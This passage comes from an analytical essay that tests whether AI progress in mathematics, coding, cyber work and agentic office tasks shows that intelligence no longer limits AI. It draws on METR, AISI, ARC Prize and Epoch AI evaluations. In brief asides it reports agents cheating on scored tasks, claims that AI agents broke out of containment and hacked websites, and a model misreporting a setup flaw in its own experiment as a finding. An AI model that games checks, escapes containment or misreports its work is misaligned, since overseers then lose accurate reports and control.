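For the same reasons, the proof is a weak test of everything else on Wang's list. It can't show how quickly a model picks up unwritten know-how or how well it copes with a locked database, because the proof required very little of either. Sola objects that intellectual difficulty isn't a single scale on which all human activities can be ranked. A formal proof needs only a machine to verify it, whereas a health policy has to work on people's bodies, through institutions, and among people who disagree about values. Some of those differences fall under know-how and experiment. Others may be differences in the reasoning itself, such as weighing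 vague evidence or guessing what a rival will do, and a theorem is much weaker evidence of how well a model reasons in those ways.

Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later recognized that its worst mistake was not considering why someone would ask. One forecast proves little, and human forecasters also did badly. Still, noticing the hint in a question is a different skill from finding a chain of theta lifts, and one may improve without the other.

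According to Bauschard, a Stanford physicist posted a proposal about quantum gravity that same week, after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. This is a more promising test of Wang's inference, because theoretical physics needs much the same reasoning as mathematics. If the inference holds anywhere outside mathematics, it should hold there. But a theory of gravity can be free of mathematical error and still be false, so physicists need observations to find out whether it is true.

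### How far mathematicians think it carries

Aaronson would be among those who take the result most seriously. In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems. He has no patience with people who set a new test every time AI passes the old one.

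That complaint is fair against anyone who named the Riemann hypothesis as the test and now dismisses the proof, but it doesn't answer the narrower question of what success in mathematics predicts about other work. Aaronson is alarmed by more than mathematics. His old list of warning signs also included AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, and he thinks those have happened too.

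Aaronson is more measured about practical use. In October he knew of no direct application for any of the 372 papers. One gives a faster way of computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but he didn't expect anyone to deploy it soon because the gain is tiny. He was sure that useful things would follow *if* mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, and he noted that people could also leave the understanding and applying to AI. In his view, then, the rest of the world will benefit only after people or AI do more work.

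In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede reject the celebration altogether. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. This is a serious view about what mathematics is for, but it does little to weaken Wang's case, because whether a model is intelligent enough to find an argument doesn't depend on whether people can follow it.

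Their point applies more strongly outside mathematics. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to Alpöge, the original proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could accept it without reading them because Lean had checked every step. No regulator would approve a drug based on 250,000 pages that nobody understood. Without a checker like Lean, people have to follow the reasoning themselves or run a trial, and both are slow.

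In a Mastodon post in December 2025, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, distinguished general intelligence from "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means. He doubted that anything like genuine general intelligence was within reach of the tools of the time, but he thought general cleverness was becoming real. Tao wrote this before any of the results above, so he wasn't judging them. The Riemann proof seems hard to describe as ad hoc. A collection of unrelated tricks probably couldn't have been shortened by a factor of 230 in five days, although some of what was cut was surely padding. Until number theorists have digested the short version, it's hard to know whether they will find a few deep ideas in it or a great many clever ones.

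### The atomic bomb as homework

Wang's comparison of the atomic bomb to homework makes sense only if he means the reasoning involved. Read that way, the comparison has some historical support. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a couple of young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible.

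But they could look up measurements that nobody had in 1940. That year the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough for an explosive chain reaction. The actual figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had to guess how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium nucleus, and they guessed much too high. A better mathematician would have got about the same wrong answer from the same guess.

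The engineers' habits mattered too. In September 1944 the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut down soon after starting because one of the products of fission was absorbing neutrons. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had left room for extra fuel as a safety margin, a decision that came more from industrial know-how than from nuclear theory. Adding the extra fuel overcame the problem.

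The Manhattan Project took years and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days. So building the bomb took far more people and time than the proof, though the reasoning was probably much easier.

Wang could answer that smarter minds would have needed fewer experiments, and that is surely right up to a point. In 1943 the chemist Glenn Seaborg correctly warned that plutonium from a reactor might contain an isotope whose stray neutrons would set off a bomb too early. Los Alamos still worked on a design that couldn't tolerate those neutrons until the summer of 1944, when measurements on reactor plutonium showed how bad the problem was. The first reactor that could supply the samples had started up only in November 1943.

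## What do two years of gains in coding and cyber work show?

Wang also cites as evidence how much models have improved over two years at coding, at cyber work and as agents. Groups outside the AI companies have measured large improvements in coding and cyber work. In a few experiments, researchers changed only the model or only the scaffold to find out what caused the improvements.

### How METR measures a time horizon

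Most of the figures for coding come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its test set has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of these tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For example, if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts every task six times.

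Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits this decline with a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who wants 80% reliability can therefore trust this agent only with tasks of up to about an hour.

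These averages hide a lot of variation. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR gives the agent its tools and a complete description of each task, and a program can score the result, so the agent doesn't need most of the setup and context that a real job would require. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. A longer time horizon is therefore mostly evidence of the model's own ability and know-how together.

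### From forty minutes to a working week

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. A few months later, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November.

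Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

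Going from 40 minutes to 40 hours is a 60-fold increase, or almost six doublings in under two years. That fits Faisal's reported doubling time of 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

The speed of the trend is more certain than any single time-horizon estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task collection had few very long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, but the human times for these are mostly estimates.

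*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere between 5 and 28 hours. The doubling time could also be off if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

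Agents also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had counted as successes. Removing those runs lowers the curve for the longest tasks, but not nearly enough to undo a 60-fold increase.

Ramez Naam makes a more damaging complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents there reach 80% reliability only on tasks of roughly 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is a bit rough, because Naam infers what METR would have measured from the models' scores on other tests. But a gap that large is hard to explain away, and we would expect it if METR's tidy tasks supply things that real work doesn't.

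### The developers who were slower with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. With AI, the developers took 19% longer (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

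This trial tested early-2025 tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is relevant to Wang's list. On METR's tests, models like these could already do tasks that take a person most of an hour. In the trial, they worked alongside developers who knew the code intimately, and the code had to meet standards that nobody had fully written down. METR thought both facts probably contributed to the slowdown, along with the time developers spent checking and repairing the AI's output. In early 2025, then, missing context and know-how could cancel the benefit of a fairly capable model.

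METR started a second trial that August and published the results on 24 February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less, hardly distinguishable from no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers had declined to join or had held back tasks because they no longer wanted to work without AI. It was also hard to time people who ran several agents at once.

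The returning developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster within a year, which is a big change even with wide confidence intervals. There is no sign that they spent that time writing down what they knew about their projects. The models and the agents built around them improved, and one or both apparently got better at finding the missing context in the code or managing without it. So part of the context shortage on Wang's list seems to have shrunk because the AI improved, which makes it an awkward example of an obstacle separate from intelligence.

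### Old models in new scaffolds

Researchers have compared models and scaffolds most often on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass.

In 2024 John Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model open files, edit them and run the code. They tested two models with it on 300 tasks and compared the results with those from an earlier set-up, in which a search program picked the files and the model had to write its fix in one go.

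| Model | One-go set-up | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | 13.0% |

The scaffold made far more difference than the choice of model. GPT-4 Turbo solved more than six times as many tasks with tools as without them, using the same weights, which is the kind of gain Wang's argument depends on. Tools also changed which model was more capable. Claude 3 Opus was better without them, but GPT-4 Turbo was better with them.

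But developers can go from no tools to some tools only once. In later tests, scores rose even though the scaffold stayed the same. Some of the same researchers wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about a hundred lines that gives a model only a command line, and ran many models in it on a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 22% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 74%.

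A slightly older version of GPT-4o solved about 39% in Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps designed for this kind of bug fixing, which suggests how much a better scaffold would have added. Opus 4.5 solved about 81% in Anthropic's own set-up, according to the company.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Fuller scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 81% | 7 points |
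| Gain from model | 52 points | 42 points | |

The score rises by 59 points from the weakest combination of model and scaffold to the strongest. The newer model accounts for 52 of those points if the model changes first and 42 if the scaffold changes first, and the scaffold accounts for the rest. Either way, the newer model brought at least 70% of the gain.

This isn't a proper experiment, because different teams ran the four combinations and the two fuller scaffolds differ. Anthropic's was fairly simple, so a more ambitious one might have helped more. The fixes to these bugs have also been public for years, and newer models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the share of the gains credited to the model. The results stop at the end of 2025, so they miss the period of fastest gains.

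METR's own practice also suggests that better scaffolds explain little of the rise, at least for the earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *METR Time Horizons* that METR ran most models in one general scaffold, with small changes for o1. METR has since chosen among several scaffolds, but when it tried two commercial ones in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, neither clearly beat its simpler defaults.

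The newer models' weights may hold more know-how rather than more intelligence, but better connections to tools and data are unlikely to be the main cause of the gains on these tests. Those connections may matter far more in a company with a locked database and three approval systems.

### Cyber work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has similarly tracked their progress in cyber work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by 2025.

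AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures task length at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's, so its horizons look much shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

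By May the test was almost too easy for those two models. AISI estimated that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. So few tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and experts' actual times could differ from the estimates.

AISI also runs two longer exercises in simulated company networks. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, and nobody defends the network. One exercise has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second exercise, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that these results don't show how the models would do against real systems with active defences.

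Small improvements in reliability can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long exercise. Suppose an agent has to get 32 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each. It needs a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. This calculation is crude because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but it helps explain how a modest gain in ability can look like a leap in the length of task a model can finish.

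AISI kept its scaffold simple and gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time. The horizons it measured therefore grew with almost no help from better scaffolds or larger token budgets. The breakthrough on the second exercise came from a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved at another point in its development. Token budgets still matter, though. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in the longer exercises and expected that even more would help, especially for the newest models. More capable models apparently make better use of a larger budget, so ability and budget reinforce each other.

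By Epoch AI's main cyber measure, the best models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in October 2026. Anyone can run a downloadable model in any scaffold, so a lack of good scaffolds probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Two explanations and what they predict

The gains would best support Wang's argument if models were already intelligent enough two years ago and people then supplied the know-how and tools to put that intelligence to use. The rival explanation is that training made the models themselves more able. In both coding and cyber work, a computer can easily check the result, there are enormous written records of how people did the work, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. Developers can therefore run reinforcement learning on millions of attempts and raise the model's ability directly.

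The two accounts agree about coding and cyber work, where both expect fast progress. They come apart in fields that lack some of those features:

- **Law** has plenty of written records but few cheap checks. If Wang is right, a current model with a firm's files, its software and its lawyers' working habits should soon do excellent work with no gain in general ability. If checkable tasks explain the gains, models should do well at finding precedents and catching wrong citations, and improve more slowly at choosing a strategy.
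- **Management** has neither good records of how decisions were made nor a way to run the same year twice. The rival account predicts the slowest progress here, even for an agent with access to every document in the company.
- **Laboratory science** does have a check, since an experiment can prove an idea wrong, but each one takes time and materials. On the rival account, models should improve first on questions that a simulation or existing data can answer.

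The fixed-scaffold results count against the half of Wang's account that concerns tools. The timing also favours reinforcement learning as an explanation for the gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

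Reinforcement learning can't explain all of the gains, however. Horizons were already doubling every seven months before reasoning models existed. And Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, pointed out that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously by August 2025 without a very large jump. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, a solid improvement but less than some people had expected. Larger models and better pretraining presumably produced much of the gains.

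METR's November update also included some tasks without an automatic check. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had seen something similar in June, when Claude Mythos 5 solved software problems that no earlier public model METR had tested could solve, but then made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task.

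The rival account predicts these failures, but they don't refute Wang's argument. Designing a useful test for METR takes know-how that METR's staff have and may never have written down. To distinguish between the two accounts, somebody would have to teach a model that know-how and see whether its designs became good enough.

There is some evidence within coding, where the subject and tools stay the same and only the scoring changes. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. When people reviewed the code that had passed, none of it was ready to use, because of weak documentation, missing tests or poor quality. Training that rewards code for passing tests could produce roughly this pattern, and so could ignorance of each project's unwritten standards. The second explanation fits the weak documentation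 less well, because the need for good documentation is widely known.

Some checkable work is simply hard, so checkability doesn't explain every gap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks on the code that runs finished models. That code is also quite testable, since engineers can check whether it gives the right output fast enough.

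The best model at mathematics is not necessarily the best at programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores on an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The three-point gap is small, and both models are excellent at both subjects. But it suggests that some of what a model learns in training does not transfer to other fields, which is a mild reason not to infer too much about other work from the Riemann proof.

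Wang has a good answer to much of this, which is that reinforcement learning is itself a form of experimentation. A model tries things, and training reinforces what works, leaving it with habits that resemble know-how. If that is what he means, coding took off because developers found an easy way to supply two of the items on his list, experimentation and know-how, and the rival account just describes how they did it. His claim would still hold, but it would be less encouraging, because other fields would also need somewhere for models to practise and some way to score the results. Connecting a current model to the right files wouldn't be enough.

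So far the evidence favours the rival account for coding and cyber work, but only slightly elsewhere, because nobody has run equivalent scaffold comparisons in law or management. METR found exponential trends like the one in software in other domains, with very different horizons, but it relied on existing tests, such as operating a computer and driving a car, where success is fairly easy to define. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that even on Epoch AI's own work, which is mostly research and writing, Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees.

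Models are improving at judgement too. A year ago, every model was "clearly below the bar" on METR's test-design task, but Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". Ability trained on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that aren't checkable, or Anthropic may have found other ways to train for judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects the trend to remain hard to establish because there are so few tasks of this kind.

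## How much of what AI agents lack is context and plumbing?

Wang's third piece of evidence is agents, which developers now sell for office work as well as programming. When an agent fails at that work, people often blame something outside the model, such as a calendar the agent couldn't open or a client's comment from last week that nobody passed on. Wang's list of obstacles implies that many of the important failures have such causes. Researchers can test this claim by experiment.

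### Holding the model fixed

The cleanest test, as in the coding comparisons, is to change one thing at a time. Researchers keep the model and add something around it, such as a file of background facts, better tools or a longer memory. Then they keep the surroundings the same and swap in a stronger model. If context and plumbing are the bottleneck, the additions should raise the score a lot and the stronger model should raise it only a little.

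This test is easy to spoil because a scaffold can contain know-how. Suppose an agent keeps failing at a company's accounts until somebody adds an instruction to look for swapped digits whenever a difference is divisible by nine. The score rises with the same weights, but the instruction supplied bookkeeping knowledge and didn't connect the agent to anything. The most convincing evidence comes from additions that contain nothing the model couldn't have produced itself.

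Sorting failures by eye is hard. An essay from Epoch AI explains why AI hadn't dealt with various emails its author had received. For some, the AI lacked context. To answer a message about a possible job, it needed to know whether the author was interested and what the author's schedule looked like. To follow up on a project, it needed to know what two people had said in an earlier chat. But another email asked for feedback on a piece of work, and there the AI lacked expertise in the topic, which access to a calendar or chat log would not have supplied.

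### A puzzle game with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of how efficiently AI learns new skills. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and then plan a solution. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Agents score higher when they use fewer actions, measured against a human baseline.

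When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By 17 November, the ARC Prize results page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

But that score came from a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to a figure Mowshowitz quoted that month in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Both runs used the same weights, so the difference of almost 30 points comes from the program around the model.

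OpenAI had found the same kind of gap in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the standard scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

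OpenAI changed both. Its own scaffold kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the older part of the record with a summary when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced only a sixth as much text. This is close to an ideal fixed-model test, because the new scaffold only preserved the model's own reasoning and added no hints or outside knowledge.

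ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games that it keeps mostly hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
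| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Without the memory features, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points, apparently because Astra made up for some of what it had forgotten by working the game out again each time. With the memory features, effort hardly mattered, partly because scores can't exceed 100%, so the right-hand column doesn't show that extra thinking is useless on harder games. On these games, though, Astra at low effort with the memory features easily beat Astra at maximum effort without them.

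That looks like strong support for Wang's argument, but the results with a fixed scaffold support it less. In the standard scaffold, OpenAI's best score rose from 0.43% in the spring to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, and no change in memory can explain that rise. Nor would adding a memory have been enough to match the average human tester in July. Even with one, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, where OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

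The score on the hidden games rose by 92 points, from 7.8% for Sol without a memory to 99.9% for Astra with one. If the model changes first, Astra accounts for roughly 55 points and the memory for 37. If the memory is added first, we need Sol's score on the hidden games with a memory, which ARC Prize doesn't list. If the new settings helped Sol there in the same proportion as on the public games, it would have scored about 22%, so the memory would account for roughly 15 points and Astra for 77. Either way, the newer model brought most of the gain, as it did with coding scaffolds.

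On this test, models lacked ability in the spring, but by September their main limit was a lack of memory. That is the change Wang describes with "no longer." The missing plumbing was two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

ARC Prize doesn't accept that the memory is only plumbing. Its standard scaffold lets a model write notes and keep them, and in its view a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. On this view, Astra's 62.7% shows that its judgement about what to write down is still imperfect. OpenAI replies that it trained its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so the standard scaffold puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Both can be true, because a model could do worse without its past reasoning and still lose less if it took better notes.

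The two scaffolds also make it easy to compare models wrongly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI's 99.9% came from the adapted scaffold ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Comparing it with Sol's official 7.8% therefore mixes a change of model with a change of scaffold. Even a standard scaffold may not run every company's models under the same conditions. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. The ranking can also flip. Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard scaffold, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but ARC Prize's results page has Fable slightly behind, with 97.7% to Astra's 100%.

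These games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Agents have also done less well at a game that takes more skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that the models play by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The agent could see the same screen as a person, so the gap probably comes from weaker know-how or judgement rather than missing context.

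### Models as new employees

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the October round, as Mantell and Stewart describe it, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

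This design gave the models the files and the accounts, which are much of what Wang says is missing. They didn't have an established employee's months of experience, but neither does someone in their first week.

Epoch AI's staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and every task would still have gone back for revision.

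No model met the standard in the November study either, but Hong found a wide gap among the top models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A month earlier, the index had put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1, but the two had tied at real work. An employer could not have relied on the index to choose between the models in either round.

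If context and plumbing were all that held the models back, two models with similar access should have got stuck at about the same place. They didn't, so something inside the models made the difference. That could be know-how rather than raw intelligence, which would fit Wang's argument, since Anthropic may have trained Fable on more office work. The size of the gap is also uncertain. With 11 tasks, as in October, 17 points is about the difference between failing two tasks completely and doing them perfectly, so a few unlucky attempts could explain much of it.

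### What went wrong, and would more context have helped?

Epoch AI's description of the errors is the most useful part of its work, because a score of 65% doesn't show what was missing from the other 35%. The errors below come from the October and November rounds. The table sorts them by likely cause, which is a judgement, and the last column gives a way to test that judgement with the same model.

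| Error | Likely cause | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic, despite many examples of Epoch AI's style | Poor judgement, or know-how that the examples didn't convey | Give it a designer's rules in writing |
| GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a faulty setting and took the result for a discovery | Poor judgement | Give it notes on how earlier experiments went wrong |
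| In research tasks, models reused existing ideas | Partly missing context | Give them a list of what Epoch AI has already done or rejected |
| Models relied on their first attempts | Poor judgement | Use a scaffold that demands several drafts |
| Models struggled to pick out the key findings | Poor judgement, or missing know-how | Give them past reports with the reasons for each choice |

GPT-6 Astra caused the plumbing problem in its own faulty experiment. Hong and colleagues explain that Astra was testing other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had accused ARC Prize of similarly mistaking a flaw in the set-up for a weakness in the model. Astra's own results contained the information that would have exposed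 Astra's mistake, and a careful researcher would have asked why so many answers were blank.

The reliance on first attempts fits Wang's list worst, because the models had the files they needed and were free to try again. Plumbing could help, since a scaffold can force a model to write five drafts, but something still has to choose the best one. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a model with that bias may keep refining the wrong draft.

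None of the five errors is plainly a plumbing problem, and only one has much to do with missing context. That's partly because Epoch AI gave the models accounts and files, so it was bound to find fewer failures caused by not having them. With these easy connections in place, the remaining failures were mostly errors of judgement. A typical company with a locked database would see many more failures caused by missing access.

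Context could still explain more than the table suggests. The models couldn't ask what a report was for, as an unsure new employee could. A good fixed-model test would let the same model ask a staff member five questions before it starts. If its score jumped from 65% to 90%, most of what looked like poor judgement would have been guesswork caused by missing facts. If it asked useless questions, that would suggest the problem lies at least partly in the model.

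Wang could also count good judgement as know-how, since much of it comes from experience that nobody has written down. That may well be right for graphic design, but it's less convincing for trying again, which people learn to do in every job and which must appear countless times in models' training data.

How good a model has to be at a task matters as much as why it falls short. Models that are 65% good enough save some time, but a person still has to find and repair the errors, so the benefit can arrive quite suddenly once a model is good enough. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. When its researcher Anson Ho had tried to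 hand over his own tasks in February, the attempt failed on every one.

### Exam questions and whole projects

Two tests from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety show how much a model's knowledge can differ from its ability to finish work. The two organisations launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, when Wang was still running Scale. It has 2,500 questions by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, from classics to chemistry. Each question is self-contained and has a short answer that a grader can check, so the model doesn't need facts about a client or access to anyone's computer.

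The Remote Labor Index followed in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals 29 hours on average. The agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer had and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work.

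No model scored above 10% on the exam at its launch, because its makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer. GPT-5 reached about 25% that August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent of October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), while GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to nine projects (3.75%).

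In 2025, GPT-5 could answer about a quarter of a set of very hard expert questions and complete four of 240 freelance projects. These results show that a model can get much better at hard questions without getting much better at finishing a job, but they predate every model in Epoch AI's study and are no guide to what agents can do now.

The two tests differ in too many ways for that contrast to support Wang, even though it seems to, since the exam isolates knowledge and reasoning while a project needs everything else as well. An animation takes hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin it, so the agent has to be reliable. It also needs the ability to judge by eye whether a building looks the same from two angles. It may also need design software that it can't operate, which is the only one of these three problems that is about plumbing.

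The reasons for rejection don't show how much of the problem is missing context and plumbing, either. Evaluators found work below a professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed work in 35.7%, and some projects had more than one fault. If a video stops after eight seconds, a tool may have cut it off, but the agent also failed to notice before handing it in. A childish drawing is more likely to come from a lack of skill.

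Gemini 3 Pro's score on the exam rose from 37.5% without tools to 45.8% when Google let it search the web and run code. That is a real gain, but Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored only about 22% without tools, so upgrading the model added roughly twice as many points as the tools did. This isn't surprising, since the exam's questions contain most of what a model needs to answer them. Comparing the same model's work on freelance projects with and without proper design software would be a better test of Wang's claim.

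### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Wang that intelligence isn't what limits AI's effects on the world, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread, like electricity or the internet. Better models are only the first stage. Developers then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which is the slowest part.

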